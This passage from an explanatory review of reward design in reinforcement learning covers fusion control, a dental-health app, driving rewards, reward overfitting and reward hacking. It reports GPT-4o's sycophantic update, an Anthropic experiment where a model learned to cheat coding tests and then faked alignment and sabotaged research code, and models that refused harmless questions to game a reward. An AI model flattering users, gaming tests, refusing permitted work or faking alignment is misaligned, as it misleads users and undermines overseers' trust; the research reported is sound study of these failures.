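Any error smaller than g also scores 1, so the agent gains nothing by reducing it further. The original settings were g = 0.005 and b = 0.05. If these are in metres, as the results suggest, an outline error of half a centimetre already scored 1. Tracey and colleagues tried a narrow version with g = 0 and b = 0.025, which lowers the score for a 0.5 cm error from 1 to 0.71 and for a 1 cm error from 0.84 to 0.47. It also lowers the score for a 5 cm error from 0.1 to less than 0.006, so when the agent is far from the target, its reward barely changes as it gets closer.

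They first tested this in simulation on an easy task, holding a plasma that starts in the desired shape. The narrow reward had the same terms as the original and differed only in two numbers. The outline error, averaged over five training runs, was 0.57 cm with the original reward and 0.20 cm with the narrow one.

A third group of agents started with a looser reward that tightened gradually to the narrow setting. Their error was 0.49 cm, which was not significantly better than the original and was worse than using the narrow setting from the start, although a gradual change might be expected to make early learning easier and still give final precision. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the agent's estimates of future reward did not adjust quickly enough as the reward changed. For a time, the system also kept learning from stored experience scored under older versions of the reward. The reward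 stopped changing about 60% of the way through training, by which point the agent was exploring less, and the remaining 40% was not enough to recover.

The harder task gave the opposite result. The controller had to form a "snowflake", a plasma shape with two X-points, and then bring the points together. This time Tracey and colleagues tightened only the term for X-point position. The averages of five runs, all in simulation, were:

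| Training | Current error | Outline error | X-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.85% | 1.12 cm | 0.67 cm |
| Original reward, trained for longer | 0.50% | 0.72 cm | 0.54 cm |
| Original reward, then narrow reward | 0.72% | 0.85 cm | 0.29 cm |
| Narrow reward from the start | 6.14% | 4.54 cm | 1.20 cm |

Agents that trained on the strict reward from the start usually failed to put the second X-point in place. Agents that started on the forgiving reward and then switched to the strict one had the most accurate X-points. Comparison with the group that simply trained for longer rules out extra training as the explanation. The switch may have slightly reduced accuracy in current and outline, though those differences were not statistically significant.

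The reward function made the narrow reward harder to learn by combining scores in a weighted average that leans towards the worst one. A number α sets how strongly it leans. At α = 0, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 with equal weights average to 0.5. At α = −5 they combine to about 0.114, so the agent has a strong incentive to improve whatever it does worst. Tracey and colleagues point out that an emphasis on the worst score hides progress elsewhere, and progress on the outline might have helped the agent discover how to place the X-points. The formula can even penalize such progress slightly, since raising the better score from 0.9 to 1 at α = −5 lowers the combined reward to 0.110.

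These results make it harder for a team to decide whether to set its reward once. On the snowflake task, the best reward for the finished controller was the worst one to start with, but on the easy task it was the best from the start. The two cases differ in how much an untrained agent has to discover, not in the reward function itself.

### From the simulator to the machine

The improvements partly disappeared on the real tokamak, TCV. On the easy task, Tracey and colleagues compared three controllers: one from before the new work, one trained on the original reward with updated software, and one trained on the narrow reward with the same updates. Their outline errors were 0.69, 0.35 and 0.18 cm in simulation, and 1.21, 0.70 and 0.86 cm on TCV. With the updated software, the narrow reward therefore gave a larger error than the original reward on TCV, although its error in simulation had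 been about half as large.

Each figure for the machine comes from a single experiment, so the order may be due to chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range the controllers had trained on, and that the more precise controller may have been less robust to this. They conclude that reducing simulated error further would help little here, and that closing the gap between the simulator and the machine matters more.

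On the snowflake task, the average X-point error on TCV fell from 3.66 cm in an experiment from the earlier project to 1.74 cm with the new controller. Tracey and colleagues credit the new reward, but the training software had also changed, and on the easy task the software accounted for the whole gain. They did not run the snowflake task on TCV with the new software and the old reward. The new controller also lost the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over, and the error covers only the time before that. The reward change improved accuracy in simulation, which makes it plausible, but not certain, that it also did so on the machine.

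### A reward chosen before a clinical trial

Researchers who test a treatment on people have much less freedom to change a reward than a fusion team, which can run another simulation. A new reward halfway through a trial would mean that early and late participants had received different treatments. Oralytics is a phone-based system that sends prompts to encourage people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. A reinforcement-learning algorithm decides when to send the prompts and learns from participants' brushing during the trial.

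In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed the reward to encourage high-quality brushing, which was the health goal, and to keep the burden on the user low. They included the second aim because a prompt that works today can make later prompts less effective. The algorithm had to be simple enough to run unattended on scarce and noisy data, and a simple algorithm may not account for that delayed effect without help from the reward.

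The reward can account for later effects instead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing tonight, but the irritation reduces brushing by 3 seconds on each of the next ten evenings. The net effect is 20 seconds less brushing. An algorithm that considers only tonight calculates a gain of 10 and sends the prompt. If the reward function subtracts 30 for the expected irritation, the same algorithm calculates −20 and doesn't send it. The thirst penalty in the grid world of Singh and colleagues served a similar purpose, by adding to the reward something a limited learner would otherwise have missed.

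It is hard to know that the penalty should be 30 rather than 5 or 100. Trella and colleagues ran the algorithm on simulated people with different reward settings and compared the results. This let them revise the reward as often as they liked before it affected any real participants.

The choice is then only as good as the simulation. If real people tire of prompts faster than the simulated ones, the prompt penalty that works best in the simulator will be too low for the trial, and further searching in the same simulator can't reveal the error. The tokamak team faced the same problem, but its simulator was built on well-understood physics, and people's patience is less well understood.

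Oralytics then went into a registered clinical trial. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the decisions the setting required and check the algorithm's design with a re-sampling analysis, which reuses collected data to estimate how results might have varied. They planned a second phase, a randomized controlled trial, for the spring of 2025. Running a trial in phases lets designers learn from real participants while keeping the treatment stable within each phase. It also leaves room for very few revisions, so most of the search for a good reward has to happen in advance.

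### Rewards for language models that write code

A language model is already competent when reinforcement learning begins, because it has learned to predict large amounts of text. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a reward function, which may be a program or another model, scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Code is a convenient case because a computer can run it. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. They sort rewards into those from tools, such as compilers and tests, those that measure similarity to a reference answer, and those from a learned judge. They think the choice depends largely on the task. If tests are available and take little compute, researchers should reward passing them. If the model has to complete a fragment that can't run,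 researchers need a substitute, such as similarity to the original code.

Designers of these rewards therefore need less intuition than a racing team does, but they still have to choose between sparse and shaped rewards. A program with one mistake can fail its tests just as a completely wrong program does, so some projects give extra reward for structural similarity to a correct solution, or for intermediate steps that a second model rates highly. Masud and colleagues recommend these extra rewards only as supplements, tied as closely as possible to the final test result.

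They also find that most of the work uses static reward schedules. These are "fixed" only in the narrowest sense, since a team may have tried many rules before settling on one. The survey left out papers that used a generic success signal without analysing their reward design, so it doesn't show how common such simple rewards are. Masud and colleagues also note that a learned judge's scores may drift as models change, so the reward can change even when a team leaves its formula untouched.

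When a reward combines several aims, the way it combines them can matter more than the weights. Suppose a program gets 1 for passing its tests and up to w for clear reasoning. If w is 1.5, a wrong program with excellent reasoning scores higher than a correct one with none. Posterior-GRPO, one system in the survey, avoids this for any value of w by rewarding reasoning only when the program passes.

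### An added signal in GPT-4o

Ordinary conversation has no test suite to serve as a gate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

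The real weights are not public, but made-up numbers can show how a sensible addition can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.4 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.4w and 0.6 + 0.9w. The honest answer scores higher when w is below 0.4, and the flattering one scores higher when w is above it. The preferred behaviour can therefore change without anyone removing or reducing the main signal.

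OpenAI's diagnosis is credible because the company could see its own training process and had little to gain from blaming its own design. But it made the diagnosis after the event, and the update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. OpenAI said each change may have contributed, and it published no comparison with a model that had every change except the new reward.

The episode shows more clearly how testing missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. Users' approval was part of both the new reward and the evidence for release, so a flaw in that measure could affect both the training and the decision to release the model.

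### Cheating on tests and wider misbehaviour

Tests are a more reliable basis for reward than approval, but a model can exploit them too. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment on what else a model learns when it exploits tests. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the test software records a success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training process, where these tricks earned reward.

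The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to agree with its developers' aims and tried to sabotage research code, none of which the reward function had ever rewarded. A badly chosen reward in the corridor only makes the robot pace over the mark, whereas an error in one reward for a language model, which brings many associations from its earlier training, affected behavior well outside the rewarded task.

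The researchers set up the conditions themselves, so this is stronger evidence of what causes the problem than an account of a failed release. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem arises, because they gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose environments where the tricks worked.

The researchers repeated the training with the same faulty reward, this time telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned the same ways to cheat, but the new instructions prevented most of the wider misbehaviour on other tasks.

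## Surveys and controlled studies of the people who design rewards

Reports from single projects can't show what designers usually do or how often they make mistakes. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had each written a reward function in the previous year. The respondents came from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error, which means training an agent, looking at the result, editing the reward and training again.

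Respondents could name more than one source for the first version of their reward. Fifteen had used intuition about how the agent would learn, 13 had used knowledge of how it ought to behave, and 15 had started from somebody else's reward. OpenAI's Dota team, which wrote its reward from familiarity with the game, began much as other designers do. It seems to have changed its reward unusually little afterwards, but the survey can't confirm this because it had no question about how many versions people had tried. A designer who trained agents on forty rewards and one who adjusted a few weights would both have answered yes, and the Dota team might have too.

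Thirteen designers had changed the reward because their agent stopped improving before it performed satisfactorily, and seven because it was exploiting a loophole. A reward edited to get one algorithm past a plateau may suit only that algorithm. These figures are rough because the sample is small and a third of the respondents had most recently worked on a grid world.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

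Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined published rewards instead of asking about habits. Three of these researchers also worked on the survey, so the two studies are not fully independent. The team reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten closely, writing to the authors for missing details. Eight groups of authors explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the agent drove acceptably. Booth and colleagues later cite this as a finding about every paper in the review, but nobody has reported how the other eleven rewards were designed.

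Only one of the ten papers fully described its problem: the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Any of these can change which behaviour earns the most reward, as the discount factor did in the corridor. Readers of the other nine could not have worked out which behaviour the reward favoured.

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning. In an earlier version of the paper, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) also treated missing attributes as only a warning.

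| Check | Sign of a problem | Published driving rewards with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 shaped rewards studied closely came with a guarantee |
| 2. Order of preference | A trip that people agree is worse earns more | 7 of 9 |
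| 3. Risk tolerance | Taking a risk that people would refuse has a higher expected return than refusing it | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents have a bad habit that the reward encourages | No blatant case, 1 subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the reward to improve the agent's performance | 8 of 8 |
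| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The check on the order of preference needs no trained agent. Knox and colleagues compare a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it stays parked. Any sensible person would choose to stay parked. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published one of the failing rewards in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator. It pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 when the car has completely left its lane, and 0.00002 for a collision that does the maximum damage. For a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h, the returns are:

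- crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501;
- stay parked: 0;
- arrive safely: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003.

Arriving still earns the most, so an agent that can drive well does better by not crashing. The fault appears when the agent can't be sure of arriving, because a trip certain to end in a crash earns more than staying parked. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, which nearly all of these projects used in training, but including it would not change the order here. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the crash returns about 160 and staying parked still returns 0.

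Two of the nine rewards passed this check, and the check on risk tolerance exposes a problem in both. Isele and colleagues wrote one of them for crossing intersections, and it is about as simple as a driving reward can be. It pays 1 for getting across and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. By the estimates of Knox and colleagues, a successful crossing returns 0.8, a collision halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20 seconds run out returns −1. If p is the chance of getting across safely, going and waiting have the same expected return when

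0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p ≈ 0.83. The reward therefore favours going whenever the chance of a crash is below about one in six. At that rate the car would have a collision roughly every 110 metres.

The strictest of the nine rewards favours driving even if the car crashes about once a kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the other eight clearly fail them.

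Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties low. To make the CARLA reward as strict as the drunk teenager's record of roughly one collision per 2,000 km, they would have to raise the penalty from 0.00002 to about 2 million. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so under that penalty it would probably learn to stay parked rather than drive. Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty mild enough for a beginner will be too mild for a competent driver, so no single number is right throughout training. They suggest deciding on the true penalty first, then starting training well below it and raising the penalty as the agent improves. It is uncertain whether this would help, because gradually tightening the reward in the easy tokamak task worked less well than using the strict reward from the start.

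The check for missing attributes relies more on judgement. Knox and colleagues list eight things that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. Each of the ten rewards left out at least one. They also tried to write some of the terms themselves and found that even progress is awkward to define. If reward is proportional to the share of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway earns as much, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much rather risk a cancellation than be left halfway every time.

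Knox and colleagues identified one loophole, which was mild. A racing agent whose reward fell with its distance from the centre of the road stayed near the centre, even where a different line would have been faster. They suggest that trial and error explains the lack of worse cases, because a designer who sees a car driving in circles will fix the reward. If so, tuning is good at removing errors that produce obviously strange behaviour, but less useful when incomplete training could also explain the behaviour. An agent that often crashes may have a bad reward or may not have learned to drive yet, and most of the papers with shaped rewards did not report the returns that would help readers tell which.

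A failed check does not show that the trained car drove badly, and Knox and colleagues did not train any agents on corrected rewards to find out. Their estimates also depend on assumed speeds and distances, though no plausible assumption would make a penalty of 0.00002 matter. The review is good evidence that competent researchers publish rewards with errors that a few lines of arithmetic would reveal, but weaker evidence about how much harm those errors did.

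### Reward overfitting

Knox and colleagues also worried that tuning could produce a reward that works only in the conditions the designer tested it in. They suspected, for example, that designers train longer after settling on a reward than while choosing it. Booth and colleagues formally defined this problem and measured it.

They call the combination of an environment, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings a learning context. Let M(R, D) be the average score on the task metric of agents trained on the reward R across a set of contexts D. A reward R₁ is overfit to a narrow set of contexts D₁ if there is another reward R₂ for which

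M(R₁, D₁) > M(R₂, D₁) and M(R₁, D) < M(R₂, D),

where D is the wider range of contexts. Suppose that agents trained on R₁ succeed in 90% of attempts with one algorithm and 10% with another, while agents trained on R₂ succeed in 80% and 70%. A designer who tests only the algorithm that gives 90% will choose R₁. Averaged over both algorithms, R₁ scores 50% and R₂ scores 75%, so R₁ is overfit.

Whether overfitting matters depends on what belongs in D. It does no harm if a team will never change its algorithm or settings. In a long project, D should include every later version of the team's own training system, and these versions can differ greatly, as they did for OpenAI Five.

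To measure the effect, Booth and colleagues used a modified version of Singh and colleagues' grid world with hunger and thirst, now known as Hungry Thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. As before, a thirsty agent cannot eat. A reward function consists of four numbers, the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order. The task metric written as a reward function is [0, 0, 1, 1].

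The researchers chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1. They excluded rewards that obviously favour staying at the water and drinking, which left 5,196 candidates. For each candidate they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns Q-values. They counted the steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes, so an agent that learned faster got a higher score. They then repeated the experiment with different discount factors and a different learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the estimates.

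The rankings of rewards from different settings barely agreed, so a reward that ranked high in one setting did not reliably rank high in another. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, τ was 0.07. Leaving ties aside, this means that the two settings put about 53.5% of all pairs of rewards in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The other comparisons of discount factors and learning rates gave values from 0.04 to 0.12.

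Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms in pairs: Q-learning and three common algorithms that use neural networks (A2C, DDQN and PPO). Because the neural-network algorithms take longer to train, the researchers used only 107 rewards, all written by people in their later study. The highest τ was 0.25, between PPO and A2C. The other five pairs had values from −0.08 to 0.13, none clearly different from zero.

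Some rewards did very well in one setting and very badly in another. Over 1,000 runs at each discount factor, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] at first scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In thirty new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank, as usually happens when researchers repeat the largest of many noisy differences, but it was still wide.

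### Rewards that hold up

The low correlations probably exaggerate how much a sensible reward depends on its setting. Random differences between runs push any correlation towards zero, and Booth and colleagues do not report how closely rankings agree when the same setup is run again. The discount factor can also change which behaviour is best, so some of the disagreement does not come from learning. The search excluded only the most obvious mistakes, so many of the 5,196 candidates were rewards no careful designer would choose.

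The follow-up tests were more encouraging. Booth and colleagues took the best reward at a discount factor of 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], and retested it in 1,000 runs at each of the other discount factors, 0.5 and 0.8, against the rewards that had ranked highest there. At 0.5 the two rewards scored about the same. At 0.8 the reward from the 0.99 setting did better, with about 107,000 steps without hunger against 88,000, so the original winner at 0.8 had ranked first partly by luck. Only the change in learning rate clearly hurt the reward from the 0.99 setting. When the rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25, it scored about 54,000, against 77,000 for the reward that had ranked highest at that rate.

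This fairly robust reward is a scaled and shifted version of the task metric. Multiplying [0, 0, 1, 1] by 0.55 and subtracting 0.05 from every entry gives [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Because every episode has the same length, neither step changes which policies are best. With PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric. Both results suggest that a reward is less likely to be overfit if it stays close to the task metric. This is easy in a grid where an agent can learn from the metric directly, but much harder in a project where the agent needs shaping to learn anything.

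### Thirty people and a small grid

A computer search shows that overfitting can happen. To find out whether people do it, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to solve Hungry Thirsty. They describe the participants as experts, though having passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were PhD students, five were master's students doing research and seven were advanced undergraduates.

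Each participant had 55 minutes to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, train agents and submit the best combination. While an agent trained, the participant could watch graphs of the task metric and of the return under their own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants talked through their thinking as they worked. They earned $40, and another $10 if their agent came in the top ten. The first 12 participants used a 6×6 grid. Many struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

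Participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions, and only two people used just one. All but one participant added shaping (rewards for intermediate results), even though every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

Booth and colleagues judged each submitted reward by calculating its best policy and comparing that policy's score on the task metric with the best possible score. They did not rely on trained agents, because an unlucky training run could make a good reward look bad. With the food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) led to the intended behaviour. With the food and water as far apart as possible, 14 did. The other 16 people (53%) had therefore submitted a reward whose best policy failed to perform the intended task in at least one layout.

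Participants knew that the positions of the food and water were random, but each agent trained in a single layout. Someone whose agents trained in easy layouts would have seen good results and no sign of a problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the same problem with Alice's robot, which encountered no lava during training. The failure rate was higher on the larger grid (8 out of 12, compared with 8 out of 18 on the smaller one), but these groups are too small to show that errors become more common as tasks grow.

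Booth and colleagues report that 68% of participants overfit their rewards, but the evidence is less clear than it first appears. The figure represents 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. The researchers retrained agents on every reward these people had tried, using standard versions of A2C, DDQN and PPO. They counted a submitted reward as overfit if an earlier attempt by the same person did much better with at least one of the three algorithms. "Much better" meant 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four more steps per 200-step episode.

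That test is easy to fail because each person had several discarded rewards, and each of those had three chances to do better than the submitted one. The test also leaves out the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen, so it can't show that the submitted reward was better in its own context, as the formal definition requires. Some people may simply have submitted the wrong attempt. A stricter test in the appendix compares average scores over all three algorithms, and by that standard 11 of 24 people (46%) overfit their rewards.

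One participant had tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The two rewards have similar proportions and differ mainly in size, with numbers up to 150 times as large in the submitted one. Larger numbers alone don't change the best policy, but they can disrupt a neural network's training unless the system rescales its rewards, as OpenAI Five's training system did. A more robust training system can therefore prevent some kinds of overfitting without changing the reward.

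### Judging each state by itself

Participants' recorded comments suggest why so many rewards were wrong. About 83% of participants ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30% said anything that showed they were considering how rewards add up over time. A learning algorithm maximises the sum, so a moderately good state can outweigh a very good one if the agent can stay in it indefinitely.

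One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. They thought it was better to avoid thirst than hunger, so they assigned 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though each number looks reasonable.

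Adding up the rewards shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the small grid. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 a step. An agent that goes to eat will eventually become thirsty and have to walk back, earning −1 a step for nine steps. Compared with drinking, the walk back costs

9 × (0.3 + 1) = 11.7.

Each step of eating earns 1, only 0.7 more than drinking, so the agent would have to eat about 17 times on each trip to make up for the walk back. But thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step. The agent will become thirsty on the way to the food on 61% of trips, and if it reaches the food before becoming thirsty, it can expect to eat about nine times.

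Reducing the 0.3 to 0 would not solve the problem. The agent would still lose 9 on the walk back, and about nine steps of eating, at 1 each, would barely make up for that even on the trips when it reached the food in time. The agent stays at the water partly because of the heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty, even though that penalty sounds like encouragement to look after both needs.

Another participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which works in some layouts and not in others. The agent loses 0.55 for each step it walks back to the food instead of drinking, and gains 0.5 for each step it eats. If the food is three steps away, the agent needs to eat only about three or four times to make up for the walk. At nine steps it needs to eat ten times, so it does better to stay at the water. This participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty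 was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but the submitted reward still contained one.

Booth and colleagues conclude that neglecting how rewards accumulate was the main cause of the invalid rewards. The worked examples make this convincing for particular cases, but the study did not test it, for example by teaching half the participants to add up returns before they began. Ranking the states did not always lead to failure. About 25 people ranked them and 16 submitted invalid rewards, so at least nine of those who ranked the states wrote a reward that worked in every layout. Knox and Stone found in 2015 that people without technical training, who rewarded an agent by hand as it learned, also judged its immediate behaviour and largely ignored how rewards accumulate.

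### Whether to keep tuning

The overfitting results are a reason to set a reward once, because a reward is less likely to become dependent on the current algorithm if the team does not adjust it to suit that algorithm. But the two can still become matched if the team adjusts the algorithm until it works well with the reward. Booth and colleagues raise this about automated systems that choose a reward first and then search for other settings, and suggest that searching for both together may work better. OpenAI adjusted its training system around a largely unchanged set of reward weights. Its success shows that the combination worked, but not that the same weights would suit another training system. This matters a great deal to researchers who use a fixed reward to compare algorithms, but hardly at all to a team that wants one strong agent.

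Participants with relevant training often got a reward of four numbers wrong, even after trying about four rewards each with graphs of the task metric in front of them. Trial and error had failed to correct these mistakes, so the high rate of invalid rewards is weaker evidence against setting a reward once than it seems. Booth and colleagues also noticed that participants who had already written a valid reward typically kept editing it. For a team deciding whether to revise its reward, the most useful comparison would be between each person's first and last rewards, which the paper does not report. The researchers have published their data, so somebody else could make the comparison.

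Knox and colleagues accept some revision, both when watching an agent changes the designers' understanding of what they want and when the designers are adjusting shaping rewards kept separate from the true reward. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend writing the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the agent learn. A team that did this could revise the second version whenever its algorithm changed and still have a stable measure of success. The Dota team did something close to this by judging its agents by games won rather than by the shaped reward.

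The percentages from the grid world probably do not carry over to long projects. A team with months to work can discuss its reward, run long tests and consult people who know the domain, while the participants had an hour, worked alone and were mostly students. But the participants had only four numbers to choose. OpenAI's reward table for Dota 2 had about twenty rows, and nobody can check them by calculating the game's best policy. Booth and colleagues also note that their task came with a clear metric, which many real tasks lack. Sony's racing team, for example, had no simple measure of racing etiquette, whereas the Dota team could count wins.

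The tendency to judge rewards one at a time is more likely to carry over. The driving researchers had far more than an hour, and their papers went through peer review, yet most published rewards under which a crash earns more than staying parked. Each term in the CARLA reward looks sensible by itself, and the error appears only when someone adds up the reward over a whole trip.

OpenAI's team did some of this addition when it set the rewards for kills and last hits to allow for the gold and experience that come with them. Few of the 30 participants reasoned this way, so their failure rate may overstate the risk for a team that does. But the team's calculations covered single events, not whole games, and it still overlooked the penalty for reaching level 25.

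## Training experiments: wrong rewards, benchmark rewards and automated search

Training experiments can measure how much harm a reward error does, which the review of published driving rewards did not do. Researchers train agents on a reward they know is wrong, keep everything else the same, and score the results with a second reward they treat as correct.

### Wrong rewards and more capable agents

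Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early study of this kind, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated tasks: steering some of the cars in motorway traffic, choosing lockdown rules in a pandemic, controlling a diabetic patient's blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward and at least one wrong version, or proxy. Some proxies had the right terms but the wrong weights. Others measured a related quantity, such as average speed instead of journey time. A third kind measured the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period.

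In the traffic task, the controlled cars have to merge into a stream of human drivers. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration, according to the description in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Average speed sounds like a fair substitute, but an agent can raise it by stopping a car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 cars are on the motorway and two are waiting to join. If the two merge, all 20 slow to 20 metres per second, and the average speed is 20. If the first waiting car stops for good, the other 18 carry on at 25 metres per second while two stand still, and the average is

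18 × 25 / 20 = 22.5.

Blocking the slip road therefore earns more under the proxy, although two drivers never arrive.

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively beyond a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply.

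This matters to a team that tests its reward on small agents, as OpenAI's Dota team did in its ablations. A weak agent may never discover that blocking the slip road increases its reward, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what a stronger agent will do under the same reward. The formal results on reward hacking allow for a stronger agent behaving worse, and Pan and colleagues found this in training.

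Other researchers have since reused these environments. Laidlaw and colleagues retested the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and found that each proxy correlated with the true reward under an ordinary policy, but optimising the proxy still led to reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds that a proxy can produce a very poor policy even when only a few of the rewards it assigns need correcting.

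The "true" reward in these tasks is also a formula that researchers wrote. In the pandemic simulator, for example, they chose how to weigh the severity of infections against political disruption and the smoothness of policy changes. The experiments therefore show what happens when an agent optimises one hand-written formula and researchers judge it by another. They can't show whether the second formula accurately describes what people want from a pandemic policy.

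### Larger models that hack less

Recent work on language models complicates the finding about capability. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, that accept both images and text. The models had to answer harmless questions about a picture and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged the results.

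Under the first reward, the judge classed 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% of the largest model's. Greater size therefore reduced hacking under the same wrong reward in this experiment, but the reward was still unacceptable, because the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses as worse than those from before reinforcement learning. Training with the second, better reward improved average quality at every size, including 2 billion parameters, whereas training with the first made a 32-billion-parameter model worse.

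Adding more terms to the reward did not always help. A third reward also gave credit for visual evidence, which it checked by looking for keywords, so a model can earn that credit by mentioning objects without describing the picture correctly. At the smallest size, hacking rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear-cut questions and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones.

The benefit of model size also depended on the training algorithm. In a deliberately extreme test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted 1 for anything else. With the DAPO algorithm, hacking fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one. With RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68%, and the share of harmless questions on which training made the response worse rose from 79.5% to 86.1%. The judge used for all these figures was a Qwen model, like the models it assessed, so it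 may share some of their blind spots.

Two studies of coding models suggest different relationships between model capability and reward hacking. In the environment that *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied, reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that could measurably predict what the automatic checker would accept, which supports the idea of a threshold. *SpecBench* (2026) compared finished coding models on tests they could see and tests they couldn't. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, but all did worse on the hidden ones, and weaker models did much worse. *SpecBench* did not vary the reward in training, so it is only indirect evidence about reward design.

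A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that more capable models are better both at finding loopholes and at doing the intended task. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the loophole was refusing questions, which any model can learn to do. The smallest model therefore found it easily, and the larger ones were better at the real task. Exploiting a test program takes more skill, so that kind of hacking may appear only in larger models. No experiment has tested this explanation directly by comparing easy and difficult loopholes in the same environment across model sizes.

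### Eureka: testing hundreds of rewards

The other way to learn about a hand-written reward is to search for a better one. Ma and colleagues built Eureka in 2023 to do this automatically, using the language model GPT-4 in place of a human designer.

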